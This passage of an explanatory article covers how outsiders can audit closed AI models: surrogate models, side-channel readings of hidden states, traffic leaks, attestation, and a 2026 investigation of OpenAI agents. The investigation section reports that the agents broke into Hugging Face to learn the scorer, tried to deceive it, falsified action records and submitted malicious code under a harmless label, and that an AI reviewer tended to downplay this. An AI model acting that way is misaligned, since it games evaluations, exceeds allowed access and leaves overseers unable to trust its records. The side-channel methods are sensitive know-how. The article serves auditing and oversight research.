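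The correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the similarities between all items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

That correction is now also disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting the best score over all layers can make the trend disappear. When they instead compared fixed layers, one halfway through the model and one at the end, larger language models still tended to score higher. They consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no agreement on what the models are converging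 to.

An open model used in place of a closed one needs a stricter kind of similarity than shared neighbours. If a fixed linear conversion turned the open model's hidden states into the closed model's, and also matched the directions that separate "true" from "false", the two models' log-odds would be proportional, and so would their attributions. Both r² values would then be close to 1. The measured values rule out such a conversion for most pairs, at least on these tests.

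Chlenski and colleagues find it ironic that the models' outputs converge while the directions of their internal responses do not. They add that this is compatible with the looser similarity measured by counting shared neighbours. Two models may represent a pair of sentences as similar and still use them differently when answering a question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to address how representations function in particular tasks. Measuring the effect of deleting sentences is a small step in that direction.

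### Models that provide no log-probabilities

These results come from classification tasks, where a model chooses from a few fixed answers. Most people use language models to write longer text, for which there is no single pair of answers to compare. The study also leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 models because it lacked log-probabilities for them.

The closed models in the study were hard to measure completely. The APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of one answer, the other could be missing from the list. On BoolQ, the researchers had to exclude those cases, which removed a quarter of the deletions in a typical comparison involving GPT-4.1. Closed models can also change without notice. Gemini gave identical results in five repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier. An evaluator may therefore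 need to test a stand-in more than once.

If a model provides only text, researchers can fit a simple formula to its answers instead. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, also call this a surrogate, although it is a regression and not another language model. In one experiment, they described 20,000 simulated patients to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked for an estimate of each patient's kidney function. The formula they fitted has this form:

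estimate = baseline × creatinine factor × age factor × sex factor × race factor

Doctors use creatinine, a substance in the blood, to estimate kidney function. They once adjusted these estimates for race, but the scientific consensus now rejects the practice. The fitted factor for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4 and 1.227 for Claude, so the models' estimates were about 15 and 23 per cent higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical white patients. Gemini's factor was 1.008, so an evaluator who had studied Gemini as a stand-in for Claude would have missed almost all of Claude's bias.

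Han and colleagues could measure this without log-probabilities or activations, but they had to suspect race in advance and include it in the simulated cases. The formula also describes only how the inputs affect the answers, so it can't show whether a model applies the old adjustment deliberately or would admit to doing so.

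## Reading a hidden state from electromagnetic emissions

A physical recording would come from a closed model's own computation, which a stand-in can only suggest, and nobody would have to provide log-probabilities or activations. This is the closest parallel to a brain scan. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a magnetic probe near the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a Llama model with about a billion weights. From the recordings they estimated the model's final hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers. Because the model is open, they could compute the true hidden state and compare it with their estimate.

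### From computation to word

As a processor calculates, its circuits switch on and off, and the changing currents produce a magnetic field. The amount of switching depends partly on the numbers the processor multiplies, so the field varies slightly with the data. In a recording of this field made while Llama produces one token, the model's 16 layers appear one after another, followed by the output layer, which turns the final hidden state into logits.

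The team measured during this last step. It is a long calculation, about 22 milliseconds on their machine, and it runs in the same way for every token while the numbers in the hidden state change. They converted each recording into an image showing how strong each frequency was at each moment, and trained an image-recognition network to estimate the hidden state from it. Multiplying the estimate by the model's published output layer then gave a logit for every token:

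recording → estimated hidden state → logits → most likely word

Only the first arrow involves measurement. The other arrows are the model's own arithmetic, so an error in the final word comes from an error in the estimated state.

The recordings covered 50 words about health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". In each recording, the model followed a prompt to say "hello" and then the word. A simpler network, which only had to choose among the 50 words, was right 97.2 per cent of the time. The network that estimated the hidden state ranked the right token first, out of 128,256 in the vocabulary, 94.3 per cent of the time.

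The two tasks are more similar than they look, which makes the second figure less impressive. The main set of recordings used a single prompt, and the model always computes the same hidden state for the same prompt, so the estimator had only 50 different states to learn. It could have scored just as well by recognising the word and returning the state it had memorised for it.

Words left out of the estimator's training are a better test, and the team held back 25. With the best method, the right word had a median rank of 54 and was among the first 100 in 67 per cent of recordings. This narrows the vocabulary to a tiny fraction, but the right word was never among the first five. An earlier version, with a median rank of 443, tended to produce words related to the right one, such as "doctor" and "patient" for "clinic".

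Some of this success may come from the choice of words. A network trained on 50 words about health and privacy could learn to favour medical vocabulary whatever the recording contains, which would improve the rank of any unseen medical word. Ranking the same 25 words with a fixed estimate that ignores the recording could test this. The simpler network had no way to answer "none of these", and when the team gave it recordings of unfamiliar medical words, it often chose one of its 50 words with high confidence.

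### The shared average

The first version of the estimator did much worse on unseen words, with a median rank of 1,327. Alhalawani and colleagues traced this to how similar the hidden states are to one another. They compared the true states for the 50 words in 17 prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.60 even when both the word and the prompt differed.

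For example, suppose two hidden states are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Only the second number distinguishes them, but their cosine similarity is 0.98. An estimator that always output (10, 0), regardless of the recording, would have a similarity of 0.995 with both. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions, so an estimator can score well only by getting the second number right.

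The same reasoning gives a baseline for the real states. If many states have the same length and an average similarity of c with one another, then

average similarity between a state and the overall average ≈ √c

With c at 0.60, an estimator that always returned the average would have a similarity of about 0.77 with the true state. For different words in the same prompt, c was 0.71, which raises this baseline to about 0.84. A similarity of 0.8 would therefore be no evidence that the estimator had measured anything.

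The team trained the next version to predict only the difference between each state and the average, and added the average back before calculating the logits. With the average removed, the similarity between different words fell to about zero, while the same word in different prompts still had a similarity of 0.55. They then changed the goal of the training, so that it rewarded a high rank for the right word among all tokens:

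| Version of the estimator | Median rank of unseen words | Right word in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the whole hidden state | 1,327 | 11.8% |
| Predicts the difference from the average | 443 | 28.7% |
| Also trained to rank the right word highly | 54 | 67.0% |

The last change produced the largest gain, but it is less clear that this gain reflects a better measurement of the hidden state. An estimate can rank the right word highly and still differ from the true state in other ways that an evaluator would want to examine.

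Lindsey had subtracted an average for a similar reason when he made concept vectors.

### What the reading adds to the text

A hidden state should contain more than the output word, which anyone who can see the model's reply already knows. It did for Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, but Alhalawani and colleagues did not try to detect lies, beliefs or intentions. If a model wrote "Sydney" while representing "Canberra" as the true answer, their method would most likely return "Sydney".

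The figures for the 17 prompts suggest that it would be hard to detect more than the word itself. The same word in two different prompts produced hidden states with an average similarity of 0.82, so most of the state depended on the word or on what all the states share. Any trace of an instruction to lie would have to be in the smaller part that changes with the context. The team varied the prompts to show that the word mattered more than its context, which helps with identifying words but not with studying their context.

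The researchers also tried to recover the user's prompt. They ran more than 2.5 million prompts through the public model, recorded the hidden states in software, and trained a second model to turn a hidden state back into a prompt. When they gave this second model states estimated from the emissions, the reconstructed prompt contained the right keyword in 88.7 per cent of 1,024 tests. For "coping", it produced an instruction to write "hello coping" once with no extra words, which is close to what the user had asked. For "sadness", it produced a prompt with "sleep" instead of "sadness".

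But each of these prompts told the model to say the word it then said, so someone who had identified the output word could have guessed most of the prompt. The experiment does not show whether the method could recover a prompt whose subject differs from the next word of the reply, as it does in nearly every real conversation.

There is better evidence that a physical signal can contain information missing from the text. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers called a recurrent state. They took such states from a small Qwen model and programmed a separate chip to carry out one calculation that uses them. From the chip's power consumption, averaged over many repetitions, they identified which of four private conditions an invented person had mentioned earlier.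 They were right for 47 of 64 people not used in the training, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. The method recovered a fact that the model had stored about a user, but it would be much harder to label a model's own intentions, and harder still to find them.

### What made the measurement possible

Alhalawani and colleagues worked under conditions that a data centre would not offer:

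- **Public weights.** They needed the weights to compute the true hidden states for training, and the output layer to turn estimates into words.
- **A fixed clock speed.** They kept the processor at one speed so that the same calculation always took the same time.
- **A known moment.** The software sent out a signal when the output layer began its work, and the keyword was always the second word of the reply.
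- **Many recordings of each word.** They collected 2,415 for each of the 50 words.
- **One user on one chip.** The processor ran one conversation at a time.

The number of recordings mattered most for the hidden state. With 250 per word, the simpler network already worked well, while the estimator never ranked the right token first:

| Recordings per word | Choosing among 50 words | Ranking the right token first in the whole vocabulary |
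|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

Human brain decoders likewise need hours of scans from each participant. A researcher can give a computer the same word thousands of times, which would tire a human participant.

The team expects that outsiders could find the right moment by matching patterns in the recording, without a signal from the software. They acknowledge that readings would vary between sessions and that a processor's speed normally changes as it works. They leave graphics processors (GPUs), on which most large models run, to future research. GPUs run faster and do many calculations in parallel, which makes them harder to measure.

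### Emissions, power and heat from GPUs

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recorded radio emissions from a consumer GPU running another Llama model with a billion weights. They used a standard test that compares recordings made with one fixed input against recordings made with random inputs. The two groups differed, so the emissions depended on the input. A similar test showed that the emissions also depended on the weights. The team detected leakage even at 100 centimetres through glass, but neither test recovers any text.

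The input test also avoided the problem of shared use. A GPU usually processes a batch of requests together, and Horvath and colleagues filled all 32 places in the batch with the same input, so the 32 contributions reinforced one another. Suppose instead that the places belong to B different users, and that each contributes equally and independently to the signal:

share of the variation due to one user = 1 ÷ B

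For 32 users, this is about 3 per cent, before accounting for noise from the equipment. Averaging would help only if one user's computation repeated many times while the others changed. Experimenters can arrange this, but a real conversation normally happens once.

Properties of the whole machine are easier to measure than content when several jobs share it. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used the power and temperature readings that NVIDIA's monitoring software gives to ordinary users. They took seven readings a second for two minutes while a data-centre GPU ran one of eight language models, and identified which of four families the model belonged to with an average accuracy of 89 per cent. Accuracy was about the same when another job ran alongside. They could also distinguish some models by their number of layers, but they did not recover anything that a model wrote.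 A model's size affects power use throughout the two minutes, whereas the content changes with every token, much too fast for seven readings a second to follow.

Fu and colleagues got closer to content on a data-centre GPU. Their model was a mixture of experts, meaning that it contains many small networks ("experts") and selects a few of them for each token. The selection depends partly on the earlier conversation, even if the new request is the same for everyone. The researchers put one person's session in a batch with 15 identical copies of a session they knew. Those copies alone led the GPU to run

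40 layers × 8 tokens × 6 experts = 1,920 blocks of work

The unknown session added a few hundred more, depending on which other experts it used. The extra work delayed the drop in the GPU's power consumption. The researchers measured this delay against four different known sessions and used it to estimate the person's age without seeing any text. For 60 invented people, their average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age in the training data.

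Measurement took 320 seconds per person, and the researchers kept other jobs out of the part of the GPU they were measuring. Fifteen different strangers in the batch would have been a serious obstacle, because their sessions would already have activated many of the experts that the unknown person's session used, in a different combination each time. In a second experiment, which stored conversations more like a real service does, the error rose to 9.6 years.

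### Timing and packet sizes

Timing can also reveal something about a model's instructions. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used GPU timing to tell which of two instructions a model was following, with 88.8 per cent accuracy even on tasks where the model's visible decision was the same under both. For an evaluator, this is the most interesting of the physical results, since the text alone could not have separated the two cases. However, the method only had to choose between two instructions that the researchers had measured beforehand, requests ran one at a time, and no third user shared that part of the GPU.

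Other timing signals are cruder. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a way to estimate a reply's length from delays in memory that two GPUs share. Refusals tend to be short, so the length also suggests whether the model refused. The method failed for about a third of newly started models, because the baseline drifted or requests came too close together for the observer to separate.

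Sharing a GPU does not protect network traffic in this way, because each user has a separate connection. Chatbots usually send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but adds a constant amount to the length of each piece, so anyone watching the connection can tell how long each piece is and when it arrives. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers on these sizes and times to recognise questions about whether money laundering is legal among thousands of unrelated questions. They tested 28 models from major providers and projected that, for 17 of them, an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of such conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that subject.

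Putting several tokens in one packet weakens the signal because an observer then learns only their combined length (*NetEcho*, 2025). McDonald and Bar Or found that grouping tokens, adding random padding and sending decoy packets each reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. However, packet sizes give information about the reply, so an evaluator who can read the reply gains almost nothing from them.

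### The privacy objection

A model computes its hidden state from what the user has written, so an instrument that reads the state also reveals information about the user's text. Alhalawani and colleagues chose their 50 words because people might want to keep them private. Many people run a model on their own device so that such words never reach a company's servers. A physical reading gets around this precaution without touching the software or leaving a record of who took it. A company that provides activations can at least limit who gets them and for which conversations.

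An auditor could avoid the problem by using invented prompts on a machine that serves nobody else. This would require the owner's cooperation, and such an owner could instead record the exact activations and hand them over. The physical measurement would then be useful mainly for checking an owner the auditor did not trust. Even a reading meant only to confirm which model is running may expose users, since both the model families and the ages were inferred from the power consumption of a whole GPU.

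Each of the proposed remedies would also make it harder for an outside evaluator to read anything from the hardware without permission. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest shielding the hardware, randomising the order of calculations and disguising the numbers during the multiplication. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that operators should turn off power and temperature readings for security-sensitive uses. Fu and colleagues want operators who share a GPU among customers to treat its power readings as the customers' data.

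## An outside investigation with restricted access

Physical measurements might one day let outsiders check a company's claims about its model without the company's help. For now, investigators depend on the records that the company gives them, as they did after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) on a cybersecurity test when about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They organised the attack on an unauthorised message board used by about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

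### Six days at OpenAI's offices

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of access for three outside researchers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then invited them twice more, for a total of six days.

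The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, and collaboration between agents. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier called for investigations that also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, and had acknowledged that these could take weeks or months.

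The investigators could not query the main model. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. The investigators therefore could not test the model's intent by varying its circumstances. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth.

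OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' written reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The investigators acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

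### What the agents wanted

The investigators had two main records, both consisting of text: more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible, through an unintended flaw in the test, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade the agents, and less by a wish to steal answers. Part of the evidence came from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI model read their transcripts and labelled their reasons, often finding several for one agent. The most common were:

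| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. They also found the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might read other attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them. They put no probability on their conclusion, call their answers preliminary, and say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones.

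The agents' behaviour supports the conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents' false belief explains this effort, which a simple wish for answers would not. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others.

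A model's written reasoning can leave out much of what the model computes. In this case there is some reason to think the agents' reasoning was candid, since they wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their reasoning.

The investigators searched the transcripts and found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to hide from humans. They warn that their searches could have missed stronger cases if there were only a few. They found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

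### A suspect model reads the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but are not confident they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a later post in which Greenblatt described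 the AI analysis as often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

### Whether the records were genuine

The agents had falsified some of their records, so even a perfect reader could have been misled. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the record of at least one action did not match what the agent had done. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but skilful falsification would be harder to find.

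The choice of records could also mislead the investigators. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit it supplied a second set of 1,196, found with a simple search for agents that used the board, which partly overlapped with the first. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. This check works because two records of the same event should agree, and a forger would have to change both consistently.

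However, both records came from OpenAI, and the investigators had to trust some of its claims about them. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. It had erased messages from an earlier period when it replaced a server, and it attested that nothing critical was missing as a result. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but outsiders still need a way to detect false records when a company has a motive to supply them.

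### Detecting a falsified response

Goyal and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem, in which an auditor sends a model an input and the developer returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers, each of which takes five numbers and answers yes or no. The substitute for each input was the nearest input that would get the opposite answer with similar confidence. They then trained a probe to tell honest responses from substituted ones, and tested it on classifiers that were not used to train it.

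| Information added | Effect on average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.50, which is chance |
| Logit | +0.08 |
| Hidden layer nearest the output | +0.06 |
| Middle hidden layer | Almost none |
| Hidden layer nearest the input | +0.05 |

These gains bring the average to about 0.69, including results from very small probes and very little data. With access to only the final answer, neither more data nor a larger probe helped, because an auditor who does not know how a classifier works cannot tell which answer it should give.

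Layers near the input help an auditor check which input the model processed, because they have lost less information about it. Suppose a model adds two numbers and answers "yes" if the total is more than 10. An auditor submits 9 and 4, but the developer returns the response to 3 and 4, which is "no". A late layer might contain only the total, 7, which many pairs of numbers could produce. An early layer might still contain the 3 and the 4, which would show that the model had not processed the auditor's input.

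In a real network, the first layer mixes the input numbers together:

first hidden layer = f(W × input + b)

Here W and b are the layer's weights, and f is a fixed function applied to each result. The probe was not given W or b for the classifiers it was tested on, which probably explains why the first layer added only 0.05. An auditor with the weights could run the input through the model and compare every layer directly.

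Nearly all the benefit for lie detection came from the hidden state nearest the output. An auditor who asked for only that state would therefore have less evidence that the reading was genuine.

The experiment covers only one kind of deception, in very small models. A company might instead run the auditor's prompt through a different, better-behaved model. The early layers would then match the prompt, so checking for a mismatch would not reveal the substitution. The fingerprint in a model's log-probabilities could expose some substitutions, but it comes from the output layer, which fine-tuning can leave unchanged.

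### What hardware and cryptography can certify

A company can offer evidence that a reading is genuine without handing over its weights. It first publishes a hash of the weights, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. It then needs to show that the model with this hash produced the reading.

One way is to use secure hardware. The processor runs the model in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. It then uses a key that the manufacturer built in to sign a statement identifying the program and weights it loaded. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured how much this slows down open models with up to 70 billion weights. The slowdown was below 7 per cent for most typical requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

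The main weakness is that the company under examination usually controls the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers with physical access to servers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key could sign a false statement.

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in the hardware. The company produces a mathematical proof that an output follows from a given input and the weights it has committed to, and anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. *zkLLM* (2024) reported a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion weights, produced in under 15 minutes for a calculation that normally takes seconds at most. At that speed a company could not prove every reply, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random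 sample.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also proved that a model's weights came from training on a particular dataset, but only for image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

Both methods could in principle cover activations, because they are steps in the same calculation. Neither could have authenticated the Hugging Face transcripts afterwards, because the machines would have had to sign the records while the agents were working.

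### How much access auditors should have

An auditor who can run the model independently has less need for such certificates. Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access because it also allows stronger attacks on a model, closer study of its internals, and fine-tuning. Sarah Cen, who also worked on the falsified-response experiment, and Rohan Alur argued in 2024 that auditors need at least black-box access. These positions are compatible, since black-box access may not be enough for every audit.

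How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues estimated how far apart a classifier's average predictions were for two groups of people, a common test of fairness. With reasonably large probes, sending more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap between the groups is calculated from the model's average outputs, so seeing more outputs is usually enough. The researchers suggest that a company that withholds activations could negotiate with auditors to provide more queries or computing power instead. But such a trade would not have helped auditors detect falsified responses from final answers alone.

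Companies object that access could expose trade secrets and personal data. Even ordinary use of a model can help outsiders copy it, extract its training data or bypass its safeguards. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, companies also fear that evaluators working in their offices could take confidential information to rivals. Negotiators have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

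These concerns are reasonable, but a company may want to protect the same information that is needed to judge a risk. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. One of its researchers said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another. The investigators could not pursue this because it was outside the agreed scope.

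### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Supporters of these "embedded evaluators" argue that testing a finished model is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and that severe risks can arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it was seeking such work and has since obtained some.

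More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they evaluate. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reported that Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. That choice does not clearly meet the second condition.

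Anthropic has since added METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Control over publication had been in dispute, and Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said that this did not describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

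OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from Mother Jones, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
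| Goodfire | Models' behaviour and internals during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and staff in advance |

Critics say this is much less than an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,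 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Outside evaluators' contact with staff is sensitive. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on confidential information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

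Despite these limits, the pilot could make some readings easier to trust. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators may receive source code and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), depending on what each assessment needs. An evaluator who can run a checkpoint can record its activations directly, and could use a published hash to check that OpenAI supplied the right one.
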